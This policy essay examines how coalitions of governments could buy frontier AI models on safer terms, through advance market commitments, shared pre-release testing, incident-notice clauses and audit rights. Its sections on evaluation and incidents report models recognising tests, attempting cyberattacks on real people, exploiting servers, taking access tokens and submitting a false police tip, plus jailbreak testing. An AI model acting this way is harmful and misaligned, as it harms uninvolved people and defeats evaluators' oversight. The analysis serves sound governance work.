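The motives for restricting supply also differ. Governments restricted vaccine exports because doses were scarce, and that reason disappeared as supply grew. The US government restricted Fable 5 because it feared misuse, and that fear may grow as models improve. A coalition can do more about misuse than a vaccine buyer could about scarcity, because it can agree to strict rules on who uses a model and how securely members host it. Such rules could make continued access somewhat more likely, but members would have to accept more American oversight of their own systems.

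### When buyers can walk away

Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues use the term "frontier premium" for the gap between the best AI systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives. A coalition can credibly refuse an untested model only if that gap is small for the work its members need done.

Suppose the best model is worth €100 million a year to a coalition and costs €40 million. The coalition puts the expected harm from using it untested at €15 million, so buying it without tests is worth €45 million. A weaker model that the coalition can run and test itself costs €25 million a year. If the weaker model is worth €75 million for office work, it leaves the coalition with €50 million, so the coalition does better by walking away from the best model. For finding software vulnerabilities, the weaker model might be worth only €40 million. That leaves €15 million, and the developer can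 safely assume that the coalition will buy the best model even without tests. The threat to walk away works only if the weaker model is worth at least €70 million.

The premium also depends on how fast the best models improve. A three-month lag matters little to a buyer when progress is slow, but it can mean a large difference in ability when progress is fast. Of the four futures that the Carnegie article describes, "Chokepoint World" combines fast progress with a large gap. Buyers would find it hardest to walk away in that future, and the United States would have both the incentive and the capacity to restrict their access to the best systems.

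Their remaining alternative would be to build a frontier model themselves, which Leicht roughly estimates would cost a group of middle powers $500 billion over four years. He also warns that Washington would try to break up the group, perhaps by offering a close ally such as Britain data-centre investment and a broad exemption from export controls. The coalition's contract with the developer could not forbid such a side deal, because it would be made with a government instead of a supplier.

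### Open-weight models as an outside option

The most practical alternative today is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Its developer cannot change or shut down a downloaded copy. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures how far such models trail the best publicly available closed models by taking an open model's score on a combined index of tests and finding the first day a closed model reached it.

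On 3 December 2026 the leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the frontier. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows daily until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Governments that refuse to use Chinese models would therefore have to fall back on a model about six months behind instead of three.

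The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In October 2026 the best open model matched the scores that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI). Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months for two earlier open models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Raschka's comparison leaves out models that developers keep private, which may have reached the same scores earlier, so the real gap may be larger for a security agency that wants a model like Mythos 5.

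Three months is probably short enough for drafting letters, translating documents and most office software. On its release in October, Kimi K3.1 Pro also cost half as much per token as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, as Willison notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). A coalition could move routine work to such a model and pay for frontier models only where it needs them. That would make its threat to leave more believable, but the frontier developer would have less revenue to lose.

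Open models have their own safety problems. GLM-5.2, an earlier version of the model that attacked Firefox, refused none of the offensive-hacking or dangerous-biology tasks in one evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Criminals can download the model whether or not a ministry uses it, so a ministry's use adds little to that danger. But the ministry would still need its own safeguards against careless staff and outside attackers, and it would have no developer under contract to fix a flaw.

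A coalition also needs chips to run these models. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which leaves less than a fifth for all other countries. Members could rent capacity from American cloud companies, but they would then depend on American suppliers again. To make the threat to leave credible, they would have to reserve enough capacity elsewhere before talks begin.

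The supply of new open models is also uncertain. Chinese authorities have discussed with leading technology companies whether to restrict overseas access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to *OpenAI set to launch most capable GPT model after delay* (2026). Under such restrictions, a government could keep using any weights it had already downloaded, but they would fall further behind with each new release.

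## Paying in advance for safer AI: advance market commitments

A coalition that can't credibly threaten to refuse to buy could offer developers a reward instead. An advance market commitment (AMC) is a binding promise to pay a set price to any supplier whose product meets a published specification. Donors used one to bring pneumococcal vaccines to poor countries, and governments could try the same for AI models that pass safety tests.

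Under an advance market commitment (AMC), the buyers don't choose a supplier, and they pay nothing until someone delivers a qualifying product. The EU's advance purchase agreements for COVID-19 vaccines worked differently, since the Commission chose the companies and paid them partly up front. The US government's 2020 contract with Pfizer fell between the two. The government chose Pfizer and promised it about $2 billion for 100 million doses, but only if regulators authorised the vaccine.

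The choice between an AMC and direct funding depends partly on how soon buyers need the product. Ahuja, Athey and colleagues found in *Preparing for a Pandemic* that buyers who want vaccines sooner should fund factories directly and bear most of the risk of failure. An AMC suits buyers who can wait and don't know which supplier will succeed.

### Why companies need the promise in advance

The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed advance market commitments in 2004 to encourage research on diseases such as malaria, which mainly affect poor countries. Donors would top up the price of a new vaccine, and in return the company would keep its price close to the cost of production. The following year, a working group at the Center for Global Development turned the idea into a practical proposal.

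The promise addresses what economists call a hold-up problem. Once a company has paid for research and a factory, aid agencies can push the price down towards the cost of making one more dose. A company that expects this will invest too little. In the model in Kremer, Levin and Snyder's *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (2020), a company that gets half of the gains from the later bargain builds as if capacity cost twice as much as it does, and one that gets a quarter builds as if it cost four times as much.

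A simple subsidy may not fix this. Suppose a fund of $100 million pays a single manufacturer $2 per dose. The manufacturer can collect the whole fund by selling 10 million doses a year for five years, or 20 million a year for two and a half. If the unspent money earns interest, the manufacturer gains nothing by building a larger factory. Kremer and colleagues show that it helps to tie the money to a supply commitment, so that a company promising half the target can collect at most half the fund. A simple subsidy can still work for a product that doesn't exist yet, because it may persuade a company to develop it.

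A product can also meet a specification but be of little use. Under the model, the receiving country therefore pays a small part of the price, which it won't do for a product it doesn't want. This safeguard matters most when the donors write the specification years before anyone has built the product.

### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

In 2007 Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia, Britain and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year. Gavi, the alliance that funds vaccines for lower-income countries, launched the commitment in 2009. The World Health Organization set the criteria for the vaccines, an independent committee checked that each vaccine met them, and UNICEF handled the purchases, according to Gavi.

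Companies competed for ten-year supply contracts that capped the price at $3.50 a dose. Each company's share of the fund matched its share of the 200 million doses that Gavi expected countries to need every year. In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the total, which entitled each to $225 million. The fund paid this as an extra $3.50 a dose on roughly the first fifth of the doses under each contract, so a manufacturer received $7 a dose at first and no more than $3.50 afterwards.

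The capped price later fell. In June 2020 the Serum Institute of India became the third supplier, at $2 a dose. Gavi (2020) reported that 60 countries had introduced the vaccine, and estimated that by the end of that year it would have reached more than 225 million children and prevented over 700,000 deaths.

We can't credit the AMC with saving all of those lives. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) acknowledge in *Advance Market Commitments* that nobody knows when the vaccines would have arrived, or at what price, without it. They compared the pneumococcal vaccine's rollout with that of the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an AMC. Coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine. At the slower rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received it. This suggests that the AMC sped up coverage,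 but the two vaccines differed in other ways, and all three economists had helped design the AMC.

### Whether donors paid too much for an existing vaccine

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) thinks the donors chose the wrong problem. Its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment* (2020) points out that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000 and that poor countries lacked it because of its price. About 82% of the fund went to Pfizer and GSK, which had begun developing their vaccines before the AMC existed. MSF argues that the donors could have set a lower price cap if they had known the companies' costs.

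The first criticism is largely right about research. Gavi's final evaluation found no evidence that the AMC sped up the development of vaccines already in the pipeline. The existing vaccine covered the strains common in rich countries, but newer ones that also covered those common in poor countries were already in late-stage trials, so the main task was to get companies to build enough capacity. The evaluation found that the AMC did increase supply, though not enough to avoid significant shortages in its first three or four years.

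On price, Kremer and colleagues reply that donors should care about the lowest price a company would accept. That may be well above its manufacturing cost, because the company has to recover the cost of its factory and may fear that richer customers will demand the same discount. Offering too little could do far more harm than offering too much, because children would go without the vaccine.

In their appendix, the three economists estimate how large a risk of refusal would make $3.50 a better offer than $2. If donors could otherwise save a year of healthy life for $1,638, a 1.5% risk would be enough. If they could do it for $150, the risk would have to exceed 25%. The reply therefore justifies some generosity, but it doesn't establish that $3.50 was the right price. The economists concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less, since both kept supplying at $2.90.

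A coalition buying AI would have a weaker justification for overpaying than vaccine donors had. The donors knew roughly how many lives each dose would save, but nobody can say how much harm a safety certificate would prevent.

### Carbon removal as a second use

In 2022 a group of companies launched Frontier, a commitment to buy $1 billion of carbon removal by 2030. In June 2026 Frontier announced another $915 million from buyers including Google, Stripe and Anthropic (*$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth*, 2026). Most of the original money was for contracts that pay suppliers on delivery. Frontier is less open than the vaccine AMC because it selects companies and signs a separate deal with each.

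Suppliers delivered only about 23,000 tons in 2025, roughly twice the previous year's total. The growth of verification may be more relevant to AI. When Frontier started, no independent registry certified permanent carbon removal with the new technologies. Registries have since verified deliveries from every major method, though Frontier's account doesn't establish that its pledge caused the registries to appear. A coalition might not need a complete AI certification system before making a pledge, but it would need one before paying.

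### What an AI commitment could look like

There appears to be no detailed published proposal for an AMC that rewards safer frontier models. The Center for Global Development comes close in its 2026 work on AI procurement in low- and middle-income countries. It distinguishes buying a finished product, hiring a vendor to build one, and stimulating a market where no suitable product exists. For the last, it suggests "pull mechanisms", which reward results instead of financing activities, and prizes tied to a shared benchmark. It focuses on the quality of tools such as public-service chatbots, but the market could also undersupply safety-tested frontier models.

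The hold-up problem would be narrower for AI than for vaccines. Developers already build frontier models for private customers, so governments don't need to finance them. But a developer might still hesitate to fund secure test facilities or extra safeguards if it expected governments to demand them later without paying for them. An advance pledge would assure it of some return.

The pledge would have to bind the governments, because in the model by Kremer and colleagues, the promise has no force if donors can take the money back for other uses. The coalition could put the premium into a fund run by an outside trustee, much as the World Bank backed donors' pledges for vaccines. Any money left when the commitment lapsed could go to a purpose chosen in advance, such as safety research.

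Ministries would pay the ordinary price from their own budgets, and the fund would add the premium. A supplier would earn little from a certified but useless model, because few ministries would buy it. This arrangement would do less to expose an unsafe model, because a ministry can easily tell whether a model drafts good letters but not whether it would help someone attack a power grid.

The body that writes the specification should be separate from the testers who apply it, as it was for vaccines. National institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute could write it together and accredit several testing teams. Because developers would have to apply for the premium, the testers would depend less on developers' goodwill than the British institute does now.

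A four-year commitment is probably long enough. Each certificate would cover one model version, with a shorter test for minor updates. The coalition would need to revise the specification regularly, but a developer that has spent money to meet it needs protection from sudden changes. The coalition could give a year's notice of stricter requirements and judge applications already under way by the old ones.

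### A €2 billion pledge with a 10% premium

Suppose a coalition pledges to buy €2 billion of AI services over four years from developers whose models meet a safety specification, and to pay a 10% premium, or €200 million, on top. If three developers split the orders equally, each sells €667 million of services and receives a €67 million premium. Meeting the specification costs each developer €80 million over the four years, and each earns 15 cents of profit per euro of ordinary sales.

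The result depends on whether members would also buy models that fail. Under a looser pledge, members could buy any model but would pay the premium only for those that pass.

| Effect of passing on one developer, if the other two pass | Members may buy any model (€m) | Members buy only models that pass (€m) |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | +67 | +67 |
| Profit on ordinary sales it would otherwise lose | 0 | +100 |
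| Cost of meeting the specification | −80 | −80 |
| Total | −13 | +87 |

The premium alone is slightly too small to cover the cost, and would have to be 12% to do so. Reserving the orders for models that pass gives each developer a much stronger reason to take part, but members then have to do without models that fail. If all three developers expect members to buy models that fail anyway, the first column applies again. The gain in the second column is also somewhat too high if computing capacity is short, because a developer that lost the coalition's orders could sell the capacity to someone else.

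If no developer passes, the coalition pays no premium, which is the main advantage over paying in advance. If a developer already meets the specification, its €67 million is a windfall, much like the payments MSF criticised. The specification should therefore require more than leading developers already do. Kremer and colleagues warn that companies with a product close to market lobby hardest over specifications and may try to have rivals' approaches excluded.

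A percentage premium also favours large sellers. A smaller company such as Mistral that sold the coalition €100 million of services would receive only €10 million towards the same €80 million cost. Holding back part of the fund for later entrants, as Gavi did, might help. The Serum Institute also received direct research funding, and a smaller AI developer might need similar help with its first certification.

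The premium, like the profit from the coalition's ordinary orders, might be enough to pay for testers and security work but not to cover the cost of a long delay to a new model.

### Why safer AI is hard to specify

Vaccine trials measure an outcome people care about, such as how many fall ill. No comparable measurement exists for the chance that an AI model will cause serious harm. Testers observe the model in a limited set of situations, and it may behave differently in others.

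A model may also recognise that it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Alignment evaluations examine whether a model acts as its developer intends. A model can suspect a test and still behave as it would in ordinary use, so the 96% figure doesn't show how misleading the results were.

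Anthropic's audits suggest that the suspicion matters. Its reviewers used tools that read a model's internal states, and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But Anthropic published little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much, as cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. A certifier can't correct the score without that information.

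An advance market commitment pays for passing tests, which is awkward because good behaviour in a test is less informative than bad behaviour. During a British security evaluation in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to carry out a cyberattack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of failure even when a model believes the situation is simulated.

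A reward would make the problem worse by giving developers a reason to train models for the test. A coalition could publish the standard but keep the test questions secret and change them often. The Center for Global Development asks whether benchmarks are too volatile to base contracts on, and whether governments should instead reward companies for building the capacity to keep improving. That capacity is harder to game than a single score, but also harder to define precisely enough to trigger a payment.

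### Narrower properties that testers can certify

A coalition could pay for properties that auditors can verify even if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Security controls are the clearest example. Auditors can check who has access to a model's weights, inspect the servers that hold them and hire specialists to try to break in. The specification could require the developer to fix any serious weakness within a set number of days. This would reduce the risk of theft, though the model itself could still be dangerous.

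The strength of safeguards against misuse can also be measured. Britain's AI Security Institute records how long its experts need to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. According to the UK government, this time rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, although every system tested could still be bypassed in some way. An AMC could pay a small premium for models that withstand a skilled team for ten hours and a larger one for those that last a hundred. The certifier would have to update the attackers' tools regularly, because a model that resists last year's methods for ten hours may fail much sooner against newer ones.

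Testing how developers handle incidents would cover some of what tests before release miss. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* treats incident investigation as a separate part of oversight, alongside audits before deployment and monitoring during use. A certifier could run a drill in which an AI agent has deleted a ministry's files, and measure how quickly the developer notices, informs the customer and reconstructs what happened from its logs.

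The coalition could also hold back half the premium, €100 million in the example, until a model has been in use for a year, and pay it only if the developer has reported and fixed serious incidents on time. That would reward good behavior outside the test, where a model has fewer signs that it is being tested. The payment shouldn't depend on having no incidents, because a developer could then earn it by hiding them.

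## Which safety and security terms a coalition could demand

Governments already test some frontier models without buying anything, so a coalition's safety and security terms are worth paying for only where they go beyond existing testing arrangements and law.

### What governments already have

Britain relies on voluntary cooperation. Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding with the British government in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. The memoranda cover public services and research as well as work with the AI Security Institute. None is legally binding, and none guarantees the institute a minimum time with a new model.

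The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Its predecessor made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that remain unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards so that it can see what the underlying model can do. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

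In an order of 2 June 2026, President Trump asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The order gives officials no power to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The White House finalised a testing framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system and asks whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer could determine whether a coalition can test American models before release, since Washington has already asked developers to hold back new models from the British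 institute.

On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have independent board members oversee this work. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

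The EU has gone furthest in law. Since 2 August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and give information to companies that build on them. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate and secure those models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

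A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Signatories send the Commission a report on each covered model and normally have independent outside evaluators test the model.

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order its withdrawal from the EU market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. There appears to be no public record of a fine so far.

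Few other governments have comparable powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and 19 other places with no frontier developer of their own. Only 22% of the provisions it found were in binding law, and only the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on their findings. A contract could therefore add much more for Japan or Canada than for France.

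### Testing before release

A coalition could ask that a single team drawn from its members' national institutes get four weeks to evaluate each new model the members will use. The Code of Practice lets the developer choose its outside evaluators, but under this contract the coalition would choose them and the developer would have to give them the full four weeks.

The cost to the developer depends mostly on whether testing delays the release. If a new model would raise Anthropic's sales by 20%, a four-week delay would cost the company about 6% of a quarter's sales, far more than it earns from the coalition in the earlier example. But if the coalition's team tests during the weeks the developer already gives the US government, the release is delayed little or not at all, and the developer mainly has to provide staff and computing power. The coalition should therefore ask to test at the same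 time as the US government, which may have to consent.

A developer could give the testers a different version of a model from the one it later sells. The coalition could require it to record a digital fingerprint of the weights it gives the testers, which an auditor would compare with the fingerprint of the released model's weights. The developer would have to list any late fixes, because even a small one changes the fingerprint. It can't hide an early release. If it released the model before the tests were complete, members would withhold payment for it and not use it until the testers had finished.

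Testing can also cause incidents. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the British institute recorded 19 cases, across ten evaluation runs, of AI agents taking unauthorized action against real systems and people. A shared team would need well-isolated computers and the same duty to report incidents as the developer has.

### Passing results to every member

A British test does little for a Portuguese ministry that never learns the result. Neither the British memoranda nor the CAISI agreements entitle other governments to the findings, and developers must submit their reports under the EU's Code to the Commission.

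Sharing test reports costs a developer little money but increases the risk of leaks. If each of 20 governments has a 2% chance of leaking a report in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 33%. The coalition could limit full reports to a small group of security-cleared officials. Every member would still learn which risks the testers had examined, whether they had found a serious flaw, and what precautions to take.

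The test team should have the duty to share results, so that a developer can't delay the sharing of an embarrassing one. A member that leaks would lose access to full reports. The coalition probably wouldn't get results from classified American tests, which is another reason for it to run its own.

### Notice of incidents

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) quotes much of the report. One model got an error from a public tool on a university's website and exploited a flaw in the university's server to run the tool anyway. Mythos 5 needed data that a state agency sells, so it obtained an access token from the agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying.

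In the best-known case, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions forbade logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. On 18 July the model came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted an invented tip that it had seen someone matching the killer's description, though the page gave no description.

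Claude's false homicide tip to Philadelphia police ended up in spam, and no investigator received it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September. The police learned of it on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026)).

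A clause requiring notice within 48 hours of discovery would have brought the news forward by only a week, to 30 September. Of the 81 days between the tip and the call to the police, 72 passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. To shorten that part of the delay, a contract would have to require the developer to look for incidents. Anthropic had focused its reviews on cybersecurity tests, and this incident happened in an ordinary web-browsing test.

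Existing law might not have required a report of a false tip that nobody read, because such a tip is close to a near miss. The EU's Code sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm, for reporting serious incidents such as a death or major disruption to critical infrastructure. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Neither requires developers to report near misses, according to research that Schwab and colleagues cite.

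Anthropic disclosed incidents including 20 false visa applications that a test model had submitted to the State Department in May and August. The White House responded by telling all AI companies to report incidents immediately. Officials did not say how they would enforce the demand or what the penalties would be (Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The Super Intelligence Force, the US government's AI task force, still had to build the reporting system when it first met on 15 October. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at that meeting, which began a 120-day period for settling the government's approach (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

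### A sample notice clause

A coalition could put the duty to search and the duty to report in one clause:

> Within seven days of any unsupervised run in which a model covered by this contract could act on the live internet, the supplier will review the run's records. If the model acted outside its permitted task on someone else's system, the supplier will tell the coalition and the system's owner within 48 hours of finding out, even if the action did no harm. If the supplier skipped the review, the 48 hours begin on the day the review was due. For each day of delay, the supplier gives up 0.5% of the coalition's fees for that quarter, up to 2% if it reports the incident itself and up to 10% if someone else finds it first. If the supplier deliberately hides an incident, members may end the contract without penalty.

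This clause covers the developer's own test runs, not the private conversations of ministry staff. It would have required Anthropic to review the Philadelphia run by 25 July and notify the police by 27 July. Anthropic notified them 72 days after the second deadline. If the coalition had been paying €50 million a quarter, Anthropic would have lost €1 million, the maximum penalty for an incident the supplier reports itself.

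The lower maximum gives the supplier a reason to report even when it is already late. Staying silent risks losing €5 million, so reporting is cheaper whenever the chance of discovery is above 20%. The chance may have been lower in Philadelphia, where the police did not know the tip existed. The coalition would therefore also want auditors to read a random sample of logs. The threat of losing the contract would also encourage reporting.

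Reviewing the logs would be most of the work. Anthropic runs each test task hundreds or thousands of times, so people can't read every log. It has since built a tool that detects and blocks such behaviour, and the tool blocked every case in the company's October report. Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the tool may do less well on new ones, but the result suggests that automated review is practical.

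Procurement law probably limits which models the reporting clause can cover. Haiku 4.5 was on sale, so a member using it could have had the same problem. A coalition would find it harder to require reports about a test model that its members never buy.

### Protecting weights and customer data

A thief who copies a model's weights can remove its safeguards and run it anywhere. The AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the models it regulates most heavily, and the Code calls for protection at least against insiders and non-state outside groups. A coalition could ask for stronger protection and for its own auditors to check it. RAND, an American research institute, has proposed five security levels, ranging from defence against amateurs to defence against the priority operations of the most capable states. It judged that reaching the top level would take years and need help from national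 security agencies, so a purchasing contract should probably aim lower.

Requiring tighter security could be expensive, because it slows down a developer's own researchers as well as intruders. Auditors can find weak controls, but a theft might go unnoticed for months. A suitable remedy is to set a fixed deadline for repairing each serious weakness, with members withholding part of their payments if the developer misses it.

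Customer data is easier to protect. Developers generally promise in their standard business terms not to train on customers' data without consent. The Dutch negotiators got stricter limits from Microsoft and the right to audit its compliance. A coalition could ask for the same and add maximum storage periods. Developers will want to keep some records to detect misuse, so the contract has to specify how long they may keep them and who may read them.

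### Model changes and continuity

A ministry that builds software around one model has to retest the software when the model changes. As of 2025, Anthropic promised customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, but this was company policy, which a developer can change. A coalition could ask for six months' notice before a supplier withdraws a model and 30 days' notice before any change that noticeably alters a model's behaviour, with an exception for urgent safety fixes.

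The developer would have to keep an old model running on chips it could use for a newer one. It can use fewer chips by moving all remaining users of the old model onto a few servers. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, so it could bring a model back if withdrawing it caused problems.

Members can detect many unannounced changes by asking the model the same few hundred questions every day and comparing the answers. Answers vary somewhat by chance, so the test would miss small changes. If the developer breaks the rule against unannounced changes, it could restore the old version or refund part of the fee.

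Continuity of access is harder to guarantee. A developer can reserve computing capacity for the coalition, but it will charge for chips that might stand idle. It could reduce the price by selling the spare capacity to customers who accept interruptions. Outages are easy to detect, and the usual remedy is a refund for each hour of lost service. But a refund does not preserve access if the developer's home government orders a halt, as one did in June 2026. A developer that withdraws a model because it is dangerous should owe members a safer replacement, not continued access.

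### Audit and exit

A coalition could demand audit rights, which let members check the supplier's other promises, and exit rights, which let them leave the contract if the supplier breaks one. Public buyers often neglect such terms. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analysed AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and found that 77% of the provisions were boilerplate. Only 3% of them dealt with cybersecurity and 2.4% with fairness and accountability.

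The White House Accord already commits its signatories to using an outside auditor, but the auditor reports to the company's board. A coalition could require the auditor to report to member governments as well, or appoint its own auditor. This should cost the supplier little if all members accept the same audit.

A coalition could demand terms that make it easier to leave a supplier. The EU's Data Act, which probably covers most hosted AI services, already lets cloud customers switch providers with no more than two months' notice, and it bans switching charges from 12 January 2027. A contract could also require the supplier to return prompts, logs and test sets in a usable format, and require a yearly trial in which a ministry moves one real task to another model. Customers would not get the model itself, so they would still have to adapt their tools to its replacement.

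### The terms ranked by feasibility

This ranking is a rough judgement based on how readily a developer might agree to each term and how well members could enforce it. The middle rows could easily change places.

| Rank | Term | Cost to the supplier | Can members detect a breach? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Audit and exit rights | Low | Yes, since a refusal is obvious | Leave without penalty |
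| 2 | Notice of model changes and withdrawal | Low to moderate | Mostly, with daily test questions | Restore the old version or refund fees |
| 3 | Incident notice within 48 hours | Low for reports, higher for log reviews | Only with access to logs | Forfeited fees |
| 4 | Test results for all members | Little money, but a risk of leaks | Yes, since the test team sends them | Replace a test team that withholds results; bar members that leak |
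| 5 | Protection of weights and customer data | Moderate to high | Weak controls yes, thefts not always | Repair deadline, then withheld payments |
| 6 | Testing before release by a shared team | Low alongside American tests, very high if it delays release | Early release yes, a different version only with an audit | Withhold payment and don't use the model |
| 7 | Continuity of access | High | Yes | Refunds and a replacement model |

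Testing before release ranks low mainly because it may need the US government's consent. With that consent, it might rank third or fourth. A coalition that expects a refusal could sign the first four terms now and require the developer to admit the testing team as soon as US rules permit.

### What suppliers would object to

Developers have good reason to worry about confidentiality, because anyone who tests an unreleased model learns about the company's plans and may later work for a rival. A version without safeguards would also be dangerous if stolen. Testing at a single site with a short list of approved staff would carry less risk than sending copies to 20 national institutes.

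Governments that buy separately may also make conflicting demands. One may want a developer to keep records for accident investigations while another wants it to delete them to protect privacy. A defence ministry may ask for fewer restrictions on a model, and a health ministry for more. If ten governments each insisted on their own four-week test, one after another, testing would take 40 weeks. A joint contract gives the developer one set of demands and one test, which may be the coalition's best argument to suppliers that already deal with many governments separately.

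Some developers want mandatory outside testing. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation built on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and a slower pace at the frontier. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to employees'. Amodei hopes that responsible practices will spread because recruits, and sometimes customers, reward the companies that adopt them. A large government purchase conditional on testing would be a strong reward of this kind.

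A company that supports a law may still refuse the same terms in a contract, because the contract would bind it but not its competitors. Anthropic might accept a test that delays all frontier models by four weeks but refuse one that delays only its own. Other developers may be even less willing to sign, since *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have met with a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

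### Whether safety terms belong in law

Critics can fairly object that rules on dangerous technology should come from legislatures. A law binds every developer in its territory, even those that never sell to governments, and can protect people who aren't customers. Lawmakers debate it in public, unlike contracts, which officials negotiate privately. A law can also impose larger penalties. If Anthropic's yearly sales matched its third-quarter rate, the maximum fine under the AI Act would be about $2 billion. By comparison, a coalition spending $1 billion a year could take away perhaps $150 million in profit.

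These are good reasons to prefer a law where one is available. In the United States, federal legislation has largely stalled. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, says this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, although the White House may resist. According to Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, California is still implementing its own law, and its choices will affect AI governance well beyond the state. In most other countries, a contract could set binding terms sooner than a law.

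EU rules may not protect buyers elsewhere either. Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over how far the AI Act's influence spreads. One view is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere but provide full safety documentation only in Europe, because running two sets of paperwork is cheap. The opposing view is that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so maintaining a less safe version for other markets would be too expensive. Both could be partly right. Customers in Japan may get better safeguards automatically, but they would not get incident reports and test results, which are the terms a contract can add most easily.

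Contracts, like laws, can also apply a bad rule to everyone at once. The Federation of American Scientists warns that cooperative purchasing can lock many governments into the same terms, some of them for a decade or more. A coalition could limit its contract to three years and provide that any stricter law overrides it.

A more serious danger is that a developer signs a mild contract and then tells legislators that a law is no longer necessary. Members could reduce this risk by publishing the terms and a record of how well the developer kept them. If a notice clause produced 30 useful reports in its first year, legislators would have evidence for a general duty to report. If it produced none, they would know that a promise without inspections isn't enough.
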